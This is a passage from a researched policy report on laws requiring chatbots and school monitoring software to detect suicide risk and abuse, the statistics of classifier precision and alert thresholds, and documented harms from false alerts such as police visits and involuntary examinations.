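| New York, second law | January 2027 | Nearly all conversational AI used by minors | Nothing | Nobody |

The first New York law is vague about how well the software must work, so checking text against a word list might be enough to comply. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law defines neither an "expression" of self-harm nor "reasonable" efforts.

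California has stricter requirements. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts and to publish their protocols. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They do not have to report how many referrals were mistaken or how many users they missed, so a rising total could mean more people in distress, a more sensitive classifier or a worse one. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Companies have a reason to flag generously, because failing to refer a user may be a violation and a needless referral is not.

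Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Under the law, a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Detecting at-risk users therefore begins with collecting more information about all users, although for phone apps this may be only an age bracket from the operating system.

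Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion-bot laws by September 2026, all of which require crisis detection. The laws in Hawaii, New York and California were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Oregon's law requires clinical expertise in deciding what to do when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Some states' laws also cover eating disorders, severe emotional crises or violence towards others. Tobey and colleagues do not list being a victim of abuse among these additions.

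There was still no federal equivalent in the autumn of 2026. The House of Representatives passed a children's online safety bill in June, but there was a competing measure in the Senate (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). A Senate committee advanced its own package in August, including a bill called the CHATBOT Act (Casper, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*, 2026). States have also turned to older laws. In October, eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

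In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that went further than any of the American laws. They would require a person to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user of a humanlike chatbot spoke explicitly of suicide.

### Duties to report child abuse

Every American state requires certain people, typically teachers, doctors, social workers and therapists, to report suspected child abuse. About a third of states, including Texas, require everyone to report it.

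Mandatory reporting laws apply to people who know of or suspect abuse, not to classifiers. When Gaggle flags an essay and a school counsellor opens the alert, the counsellor has a duty to report if the essay gives reason to suspect abuse. When a chatbot's classifier flags the same words and nobody reads the flag, it is doubtful that anyone has a duty to report. A company reviewer who reads the flag probably has a duty in Texas, but in California only if the reviewer belongs to one of the listed professions. Companies therefore have an incentive not to hire licensed social workers to review flags, because doing so may create reporting duties that they would avoid by using untrained staff or no reviewers.

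Federal law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse images, child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of them. It does not require them to search for these crimes. The reporting duty does not cover a child's written account of a parent's beatings.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a serious crime against someone's life or safety. That could include a child's post about violence at home, but not suicidal thoughts, which are not a crime. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users write. A service that voluntarily scans for abuse may therefore have to report what it flags, while one that never scans is less likely to become aware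 of anything it must report.

### Facebook's suicide-detection programme

Facebook's programme was subject to both kinds of rule. The company began testing the software in the United States in March 2017 and announced its extension to most of the world that November. A classifier scored posts partly on their wording and partly on friends' comments, such as "Are you OK?". Human reviewers read the high-scoring posts and could show the user helpline numbers or, if the danger seemed immediate, contact local emergency services. A year later Facebook reported that it had helped responders reach about 3,500 people, a figure that does not show how many of them had been in danger.

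American law neither required nor prohibited Facebook's suicide-detection programme. HIPAA did not apply, and users could not opt out. Facebook excluded the EU because of the GDPR. In November 2020 it introduced a reduced version there that could automatically remove harmful posts or make them less visible. This version did not send posts to reviewers who might call for help, a step the company was still discussing with the Irish data protection regulator. Europeans therefore had more control over who learned about their state of mind, but they lost any chance of rescue that the alerts offered.

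Under newer American laws, Meta appears to need consent to score private posts for suicide risk in Washington State, while in California any Meta chatbot that counts as a companion must refer suicidal users to a crisis service. If someone in Sacramento wrote the same suicidal message in a Facebook post and then to such a chatbot, only the message to the chatbot would trigger that duty.

### The lawsuit in Lawrence, Kansas

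Public schools are part of the government, so the US Constitution limits what they can scan. In August 2025 nine current and former high school students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over its use of Gaggle, which it had hired in 2023 for $162,000. They allege that the district violated the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches. The complaint, as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, describes "drag-net searches and seizures of all students' protected expression" without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

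The Fourth Amendment claim depends mainly on whether a school needs grounds for suspicion before it scans a student's account. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a school may search a student on reasonable grounds, a lower standard than the police must meet. It later allowed random drug tests, without any suspicion, for athletes and students in other extracurricular activities. A school can argue that scanning is less intrusive than a urine test and that the accounts belong to the district. Students can answer that those activities were optional, while everyone needs an account for homework.

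Several of the students were journalists, which is why they made a First Amendment claim. The district had agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists so that Gaggle would not scan their confidential material, but the students allege that it never did, as Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*.

The district stopped using Gaggle in the summer of 2025 and moved to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote. It denies wrongdoing. It defends continued monitoring partly by citing the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. That federal law makes some internet funding conditional on filtering obscene images and monitoring minors' online activity. But its text includes a disclaimer that it does not require schools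 to track the internet use of any identifiable person, so it is weak support for software that reports pupils by name.

In November 2025 the students added four claims to their lawsuit. *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (The Lawrence Times, 2025) reports that one accuses a principal of trying to prevent a student from reporting on the case, and the others concern the district's slow response to a public records request. Judge Kathryn Vratil has ruled for the students on the records, calling the district's conduct "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", and ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. The superintendent had testified that concern for student privacy was one reason for the delay.

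That ruling does not decide whether the scanning was lawful. A jury trial is set for 4 January 2027 and should last eight to ten days. A verdict would bind only the parties, but a finding against the district would give other schools a reason to reconsider similar contracts.

### A 15-year-old tells a chatbot about abuse

Suppose in August 2027 a 15-year-old girl types to a companion chatbot, "Mum's boyfriend broke my wrist and she told the hospital I fell." Her account is linked to her mother's, and the company knows her age. The next evening, in a new conversation, she writes, "I don't want to be alive tomorrow."

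California law does not require the company to detect anything in the first message. Adam's Law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a crisis protocol only for suicide and self-harm. It lets the chatbot give children information about abuse and forbids it to discourage them from telling an appropriate adult. A licensed social worker on the company's staff who reviewed the message would probably have to report it, while an ordinary moderator could choose whether to.

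The second message does create a duty. The chatbot must refer her to a crisis service. If the company judges the threat credible and imminent, it must also notify the linked parent and tell the girl it is doing so, give her a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. A California State Senate summary describes notifying a parent as a requirement, but under the statute the company can connect the girl to a crisis line instead.

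The company may not use the parental option if it would risk serious harm to the child. Here it clearly might, since the mother covered up the injury. But a classifier trained only on suicidal language would not flag the message about the wrist, so the company might alert the mother without knowing about the injury or the cover-up. The exception protects the girl only if the company also detects abuse, which the law does not require. Children's accounts have long-term memory switched off by default, but the law exempts information needed for a child's safety, so the company may keep the first message for this purpose.

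Two other provisions carry more risk for her. If the company learns that a child has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable, this time with no exception for a dangerous parent. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and parents keep any right they have under state privacy law to request their child's data. Beforehand, the company has to warn children with linked accounts that it may notify a parent about risks to their safety or well-being, which might deter a girl from ever mentioning the wrist.

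In New York, the first message again creates no duty to detect, and chatbot company staff are generally not on the state's list of people who must report. After the second message, the state's first law requires only a referral to a crisis service. The mother receives no alert, which is safer for this girl, but another 15-year-old with a loving parent at home might have been better off in California.

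The second New York law, set out in the bill in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars a chatbot talking to a minor from using information about her health, well-being or personal life that she gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The rule has no exception for safety. When she writes the second message, the chatbot may not use the first, so it can't steer her away from confiding in her mother. It is unclear whether a separate safety classifier could still connect the two messages.

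The first New York law covers only chatbots that, among other things, ask unprompted questions about emotions, but the second bans asking minors such questions. A company that obeys the second could argue that its chatbot for teenagers is no longer an "AI companion" and so doesn't need suicide detection. The attorney general could reply that the product still counts as one because it asks adults those questions. The outcome might depend on whether the company runs one chatbot for everybody or a separate one for teenagers.

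## Base rates, thresholds and the weighing of errors

An operator that looks for suicidal users, whether by law or by choice, has to decide how strong the evidence must be before its software flags someone. Because few of the people it scans are suicidal, a classifier can do well in tests and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Precision when cases are rare

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which is the share of scanned people who really belong to the category:

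> precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The first product is the share of people the classifier flags correctly. The second, which appears only in the denominator, is the share it flags by mistake.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that base rate, a million users would include 1,500 such people. A classifier with 90% sensitivity would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. With 99% specificity, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of its 11,335 flags would be correct.

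Better sensitivity would barely improve precision, which would still be only 13% if the classifier found all 1,500 cases. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the wrong flags to about 1,000 and lift precision to 57%.

Many operators add human review. The table shows the result for a million users if reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases they see, clear 95% of the false ones, and make mistakes unrelated to the software's.

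| System | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 1,350 | 999 | 150 | 57% |
| First classifier plus human review | 1,215 | 499 | 285 | 71% |
| 52% sensitivity, 63% specificity | 780 | 369,445 | 720 | 0.2% |

The last row uses the error rates that Kelley and colleagues measured when they tried to predict depression questionnaire results from tweets. At this base rate, a flag from such a model would give almost no information about the person, so 90% and 99% are generous assumptions for software that infers a condition.

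Review raises precision to 71%, but it nearly doubles the missed cases and requires reading the conversations of 11,335 people. At five minutes each, that would take about 24 full-time reviewers for every million weekly users. The 71% figure depends on reviewers making different mistakes from the software, even though both read the same text. If reviewers cleared only 70% of the false flags, precision would be 29%.

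A much larger share of the same classifier's flags would be correct where cases are common. In the counselling questions that Schirmer and colleagues collected, 8% described trauma. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 89% of the flags there would be correct. At a base rate of 0.15%, a specificity of about 97% would produce the 4% precision reported for Samaritans Radar, so that figure does not show that the software was terrible.

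### How firm the 0.15% is

OpenAI's figure itself comes from automated detection. The company calls it an initial estimate that may change materially, and says its system has to produce some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It does not publish the system's precision or sensitivity.

If the 0.15% figure is based on raw flags, the true number of cases is the number of flags multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity. With 50% precision and 90% sensitivity, 1,500 flags would correspond to about 830 real cases. With 90% precision and 50% sensitivity, they would correspond to 2,700. The precision of the first classifier in the table would then be 7% or 20%, respectively, instead of 12%. That is poor in every case, but an operator that plans its staffing around 1,500 cases could be badly wrong.

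The base rate also depends on whether the software judges people or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a precision of 4%. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag if each message carried an independent 1% risk. In practice the errors would cluster in a small share of users, such as crime novelists. Even so, an operator that acts on single flagged messages needs a specificity far higher than 99%.

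### A rule for choosing the threshold

The operator can reduce false positives by raising its threshold, but it will then miss more real cases. OpenAI has lowered its own thresholds. Its *Helping people when they need it most* reports that some content got past its safeguards, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity, and that the company was tuning the thresholds in response.

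A standard rule from decision theory sets the threshold by comparing the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a particular person is a real case, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the operator flags the person, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

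> (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Even the first classifier is then worth running. With each false alarm counted as 1 and each miss as 50, its errors add up to 17,485, while scanning nobody and missing all 1,500 people would give a total of 75,000. But 12% is only the average probability among the people it flags. Some may have a 60% chance of being real cases and others less than 1%, and under the rule the operator should not flag the second group.

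Human review lowers the total cost to 14,749, a smaller gain than the jump in precision suggests. Reviewers clear 9,486 false flags but also dismiss 135 real cases, so review would raise the total cost if a miss were more than about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. The total also leaves out the harm to the 11,335 people whose conversations the reviewers read. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, review stops being worthwhile once having a stranger read your conversation is more than about a quarter as bad as a false alarm.

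### What the rule takes for granted

#### The score is a real probability

The rule requires a calibrated score, meaning that of 100 people who score 0.3, about 30 are real cases. Many models are trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, which inflates their scores. Suppose such a model gives 0.83 to "I keep thinking everyone would manage fine without me". Adjusted for a base rate of 0.15%, the probability is only about 0.7%, which is below the 2% threshold. To apply that threshold, the operator would have to set the model's cut-off at about 0.93.

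In the related field of suicide and self-harm prediction, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models, mostly based on health records, in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. Developers had checked calibration for only 15 models. They had artificially balanced the data for 41 and corrected the resulting scores for just one of those. Even some of the better models for suicide deaths overestimated risk by a factor of two to four among the highest-scoring 0.5% of people, whom an operator would be most likely to flag.

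#### Help follows a flag

The simple rule assumes that a correct flag removes the whole cost of a miss. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) also count the cost that remains after a correct flag, using a model that estimates the risk that a tumour is ovarian cancer. They measure costs as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill, which is 95 for a missed cancer, 5 for unnecessary surgery and 15 for a cancer that doctors find, since treatment can fail or cause harm. The benefit of finding a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

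This correction could be large for alerts about suicide. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm but an alert prevents the harm only one time in ten, the benefit of a correct flag equals the harm of 5 false alarms, and the threshold rises from 2% to 17%. The first classifier would then do more harm than good, because the benefit of its 1,350 correct flags would equal the harm of 6,750 false alarms, and it raises 9,985. If nobody can act on a flag, no level of accuracy justifies it. NPR reported that ChatGPT sends no alert for users who have not named a trusted contact, so for them the benefit of detection depends on what the chatbot itself does, such as suggesting a crisis line.

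#### One cost for every response

Wynants and colleagues point out that doctors need a higher probability to justify surgery than to justify a scan. An operator likewise needs a separate threshold for each response. The false-alarm counts in this table are invented, but the thresholds follow from them.

| Response to a flag | False alarms the operator would accept to find one real case | Threshold |
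|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number in the chat | 200 | 0.5% |
| Notify a contact the user chose | 20 | 5% |
| Send the police | 3 | 25% |

False positives can also do more harm as the number of flags grows. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, false positives delay treatment for the patients who need it. Similarly, a reviewer with 9,985 harmless conversations in the queue reaches the urgent ones later.

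#### A common scale

The rule adds up deaths, broken confidences and embarrassment as if they were measured in the same unit. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life years as that unit, but Wynants and colleagues observe that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and that the patients' views ultimately matter more. They suggest asking how many false positives people would tolerate to find one true case, then testing the model over the range of reasonable answers. If answers run from 10 to 200, the threshold could be between 9% and 0.5%.

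#### The same person bears both costs

A woman who accepts the risk of unnecessary surgery from cancer screening may also be the one whose cancer it catches. With scanning, the 9,985 people flagged by mistake gain nothing from the 1,350 correct flags. Since nobody knows beforehand which group they will be in, a reasonable person might accept the rule in advance. That argument works for someone who has agreed to the rule, but the risks are not equal. Someone who writes horror stories or comforts suicidal friends is more likely to be flagged by mistake, and someone who lives with an abuser has more to lose from an alert.

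Errors also have costs for the operator. California's chatbot law, for example, can penalise a missed referral but not a needless one. A company that considered its own costs when setting the threshold would set it lower than its users might choose.

### Penalising late detection

Software that follows someone's posts over weeks also needs a way to determine when it has enough evidence to raise an alert. eRisk, a research programme that has run competitions in early detection since 2017, uses a score that penalises delay. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes this year's depression task. The organisers released each Reddit user's discussions one round at a time. After each round the software either raised an alert, which was final, or waited. The score, ERDE50, is the average penalty per user, so lower is better.

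| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Depressed user, no alert | 1 |
| Depressed user, alert at round k | 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − 50)) |
| User without depression, alert | 0.1296 |
| User without depression, no alert | 0 |

The penalty for delay rises sharply, from close to zero at round 40 to 0.5 at round 50 and almost 1 at round 60. A correct alert at round 8 scores about the same as one at round 40, and a correct alert at round 60 scores about the same as missing the case entirely. For a real operator, late help would usually still be worth something.

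These weights make a miss about eight times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 11% under the rule. With the same weights, the first classifier would be barely worth running on the million ChatGPT users. Its weighted error total would be 1,444, against 1,500 for software that never raised an alert.

Chiu's system raised an alert only after three confident rounds in a row, so that one gloomy post would not trigger it. On the official test, its main version had a precision of 80% and a sensitivity of 65%, and half of its correct alerts came by round 8. About 11% of the people in its training data were depressed. If the proportion was similar in the test group, the same error rates would give a precision below 5% for a condition that affects 0.15% of people.

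In Chiu's validation tests, nine users without depression scored above 0.90 throughout. Chiu describes them as people who write with empathy about depression. No threshold on the score would have separated them from the depressed users.

ERDE50 gives a false alarm the same penalty whenever it happens. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder*, a 2025 paper on a similar competition, argues that a false alarm based on very little evidence may be more serious than a late one about someone whose posts are already ambiguous. The choice of penalties can also affect how a model behaves, because they can be built into its training, as in *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025), which uses ERDE to design the training objective.

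### Predicting suicide itself

Operators care about suicidal talk largely because suicide or self-harm may follow it. Researchers have spent years trying to predict these outcomes directly, mainly from health records, and the main dispute has been over precision.

Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 64 models tested on more than 14 million people. Most had good overall accuracy, but when they predicted that someone would die by suicide, most were right 1% of the time or less. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

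Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) argued in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* that low precision can be good enough when the outcome is death and the response is cheap. They simulated two responses for American adults with a family doctor. Follow-up phone calls cost $96 a year and cut suicide attempts by 17%, while a course of cognitive behavioural therapy cost $1,088 and cut them by 53%. If society will pay up to $150,000 for a year of healthy life, the calls are cost-effective when a model predicts attempts with at least 0.8% precision, and therapy when it does so with at least 1.7%. Several existing models meet those standards. For comparison, doctors already offer stroke-prevention drugs to some patients whose yearly risk is about 1%.

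The argument is sound within its limits, but the simulation leaves out any harm from being labelled a suicide risk because there were no data on it. The evidence that the responses work also comes mostly from people who had sought emergency help, often after an attempt, rather than from people flagged by software.

Ross and colleagues' figures also show what a ratio of 50 to 1 implies. Ross and colleagues assume that 8.8% of attempts are fatal. Suppose that one in ten of the people a classifier correctly flags would otherwise attempt suicide, and that each of them receives the calls. About one correct flag in 670 would then prevent a death. Leaving non-fatal attempts aside, an operator willing to accept 50 false alarms for each correct flag is accepting about 33,000 for each life saved. Many people would accept that many unneeded helpline messages to save a life, but fewer would accept that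 many needless police visits.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines 53 recent studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models identified fewer than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, with a specificity of 93% to 95%. Studies that compared selected cases with selected controls reported a much higher sensitivity for self-harm (82%), but Spittal and colleagues note that critics say this design overestimates accuracy.

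They summarise accuracy with the likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which measures how many times more likely a model is to flag a real case than a non-case. The models had ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. The table gives their estimates of precision for a model with a ratio of 10.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
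| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Even the bottom rows overstate how useful the models are to doctors, who most need to know about the next few days or weeks, when the base rate is lower than over a year. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate either to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive care. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of everyone who comes in after self-harm and offer all of them effective aftercare.

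Seyedsalehi and colleagues disagree that the field has failed. They identified five models that ranked patients well and were adequately calibrated on new data, and they call blanket criticism of such models unsupported by the evidence. They also report the argument that services with limited resources have to prioritise somehow and currently rely on clinicians' judgement. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' assessments predicted attempts only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.67 over the next month and 0.60 over six months.

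Most of the models in both reviews concern patients already in contact with health services. An operator that scans the public works near the top of the table, where precision is lowest, and usually has no clinician to offer an assessment. However, recognising a disclosure is easier than predicting an act. In the audit of the Ash chatbot, the model's likelihood ratio for suicidal content was about 119, although that is based on only six real cases. The hypothetical reviewers described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would have an AUROC of at least 0.92. That is plausible for judging whether someone wrote about suicide, but far better than the clinicians achieved when predicting who would attempt it.

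## False positives and the harm they do

After a wrong flag, a student may spend a few minutes in a counsellor's office, or armed police may come to the family's home at night. Most of the evidence comes from American schools, where records requests, board meetings and lawsuits have revealed what the software flagged and how staff responded. School software mainly screens for signs of suicide, self-harm and violence, so these cases are only indirect evidence about classifiers for trauma or abuse.

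### Why software flags harmless text

Most false positives that reporters have described have one of five causes. The table gives an example of each, taken from three sources. Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025) is an Associated Press investigation of school monitoring. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* summarises a New York Times investigation of a Missouri district. Student Privacy Compass, a website that advises schools, collected earlier press reports.

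| Cause | Reported case | What would have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | An assignment on the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* | Recognising the title |
| Figure of speech | Friends sarcastically telling each other to die | The rest of the conversation |
| Fiction and homework | 26 alerts waiting for one administrator because a class was researching suicide | The lesson plan |
| Someone else's life | A student editing a friend's college essay that mentioned mental health | Whose essay it was |
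| The past read as the present | A poem that a girl had written years before | The date of the poem |

A good language model would recognise the novel. In the other four cases, the deciding fact is not in the flagged words. Gaggle's employees check a screenshot before the company alerts a school, but a screenshot seldom shows what a teacher assigned or when a student wrote a poem, so the employees are likely to repeat many of the software's mistakes. An operator could give the software more context, such as file dates and whole conversations, but only by collecting more private writing.

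Missing context also makes false positives hard to count. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 posts that Bluesky, a social network, labelled harmful but human judges considered safe. Some were replies that the judges read without the conversation above them, so it was unclear whether Bluesky or the judges were wrong. Others were images, including body art that resembled self-harm.

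Schools sometimes assign the kind of writing that their software flags. In Minneapolis, according to Student Privacy Compass, Gaggle flagged a phrase about feeling depressed in a journal a student kept for lessons on emotional skills. The flag was correct if the software was meant to detect any writing about low mood, but the student was doing what the course required.

### Alert figures from five districts

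Monitoring companies rarely publish their false-alert rates, as Lurye notes, so outsiders depend on schools that keep their own records. The table combines Lurye's figures with those from The Hechinger Report and The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

| District | Software and period | Alerts | What else the district reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | Gaggle, ten months | Over 1,200 | Staff judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework |
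| Vancouver, Washington | Gaggle, October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment | About one student in four at an arts school |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | Gaggle, 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 alerts for suicide and 168 for harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Gaggle, four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations |
| New Franklin, Missouri | Bark, since 2022 | Hundreds of thousands | About 400 students |

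The Lawrence data come closest to a measure of precision. Staff considered a little over a third of the alerts to be real issues, even though Gaggle has human reviewers check alerts before they reach the school. Homework triggered about one alert in six. The figures don't show how many of the 400 or so real issues involved a student in danger, so precision for serious risk could be far lower than a third.

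Vancouver's 10% does not by itself show that the software flagged too many students. In Missouri, 11.7% of students surveyed in 2024 said they had seriously considered suicide. However, Vancouver's alerts also covered threats, bullying and other matters, and the software may have flagged students other than those at risk. The higher share at the arts school may simply reflect how much its students write.

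The Polk County figures are hard to compare with the others because the district's safety officers probably saw only the alerts that someone already considered serious. The district has more than 100,000 students, and its safety programme received about one alert a year for every 800 of them, while in Vancouver one student in ten was the subject of an alert. New Franklin had at least 500 alerts for every student, too many for anyone to investigate one by one.

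### Interviews, deleted work and outing

The mildest consequence is an awkward conversation. Bryn Foster, a student at the Vancouver arts school, had to go to the principal's office because of a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told the reporters she was glad the school was being safe but found it a bit much.

Students can also lose their work. In Lawrence, Gaggle automatically deleted photographs by members of a photography class after flagging them for nudity, and the principal's office called the students in. Some had backups, which showed that the photographs contained no nudity. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, even the administrators could not see the flagged images. A student without a backup could not prove the mistake.

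A false positive can expose something unrelated to any danger, such as a student's sexuality. In Evergreen, a school district in Washington State, software flagged at least a dozen students because they had stored or sent files containing the word "gay". According to The Pitch, Gaggle announced in early 2023 that it would stop flagging "gay" and "lesbian" in assignments and chats.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit organisation in Washington, DC, surveyed students in summer 2024 for *Out of Step* (2025). Among students at monitored schools, 12% said that monitoring had outed them or another student at their school as LGBTQ+, compared with 19% a year earlier. Among LGBTQ+ students, the figure was 18% in 2024, compared with 29% when CDT asked a similar question in 2022.

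These percentages are not the share of students whom monitoring has outed, because the question also covers other students. One case that a whole school hears about can produce hundreds of "yes" answers. The fall after 2023 fits Gaggle's change of policy, but reports of police contact fell over the same period, so the cause may be more general. CDT's next survey report, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), found that neither problem had become more common in the 2024–25 school year.

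### Police at the door

Police woke a 16-year-old girl and her family in the Missouri district because the software had flagged an old poem she had written. CIRICS's *Spying on students to prevent suicide*, from a Quebec research centre, describes what appears to be the same visit. Three officers came, and her parents took her down to the living room for questioning. She was in no danger, but the visit shook her badly. Her father objected that the school had sent people with guns instead of a social worker.

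A guidance counsellor told the girl's mother that she had felt she had no choice, because she could never have forgiven herself if she had done nothing and the girl had come to harm. But it was the family who bore the consequences of the false alarm.

The response to an alert can depend more on the time of day than on the strength of the evidence. A counsellor can ask a student about a flagged poem during the school day, but at midnight the school is empty, so staff who receive the alert may ask the police to check on the student. In CDT's 2024 survey, 42% of teachers at monitored schools said that monitoring continued outside school hours. Asked who received alerts then, 23% named public safety bodies such as the local police, and 27% did not know.

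Police may hear of an alert before a student's parents do. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reports that a ninth grader's parent told CDT the school's monitoring had led to a call to the police before anyone informed the family. The officers questioned the boy.

Police contact seems to have become less common. In 2022, 44% of teachers at monitored schools knew of a student whom the police had contacted because of monitoring. That share fell to 38% in 2023 and 24% in 2024. The survey question, like the one about outing, covers a whole school and includes correct flags and threats of violence as well as mistakes.

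### Involuntary examinations and arrests

Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities require a psychiatric examination of someone who appears to be a danger to themselves or others, even against that person's will. Safety officers in Polk County told the school board that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 such cases, about one alert in seven. The published figures do not show how many of the 72 were warranted.

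Sending a student for an examination can be reasonable even if doctors quickly send the student home, because an examination is meant to find out whether there is a danger. To judge the programme, the public would need to know how often doctors found a serious risk and whether a voluntary appointment would have worked as well. The examination can also harm students even when the flag is correct. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told Lurye that many children remember it as traumatic and damaging. Under the threshold rule, a response this intrusive needs much stronger evidence than a call home does.

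The harshest documented case involved a perceived threat rather than a disclosure, but the same software looks for both. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a school chat after friends teased her about her tan. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, required a psychological assessment and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

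Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, replied that the product is meant to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police, and that the school had not used it that way. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. A company that sells monitoring software there can foresee that some jokes will reach the police, whatever it intends.

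### How schools and vendors defend monitoring

Schools defend the software mainly on the grounds that it catches real emergencies. Officials in Lawrence say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one board member, Anne Costello, described the false alarms as a trade "for the greater good". In Neosho, Missouri, the school counsellor Tracy Clements had dismissed an early version of such software as a toy. Within weeks she received an alert about a student's search. She could not reach the parents, so she drove to the student's home, found signs of an imminent attempt and arranged help.

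Her case is strong evidence that a correct alert can matter a great deal, but not of how often it does. GoGuardian, which makes the software used in Neosho, credits it with ending student suicides there, which had averaged two a year and then stopped for four years. Clements also credits the district's earlier work on teaching students to cope and to find help. The company says that counties using its software have youth suicide rates 26% lower, but those counties may have already differed from the others before they bought it. Ellen Yan, who then ran GoGuardian's suicide-alert product, said in an NPR story carried by KRCU (2021) that there was "not a lot of data at the national level" on suicide prevention. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, using a measure it designed.

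Some staff see benefits even in false alarms. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, said that an alert gives her a chance to meet a student she may not know and build a relationship. That defence is reasonable when a counsellor responds, but not when the police do, and it depends on how many alerts there are. In the Missouri district that Reason describes, alerts take up about a quarter of the counselling director's time and a third of the other counsellors', which they could otherwise spend with students who ask for help.

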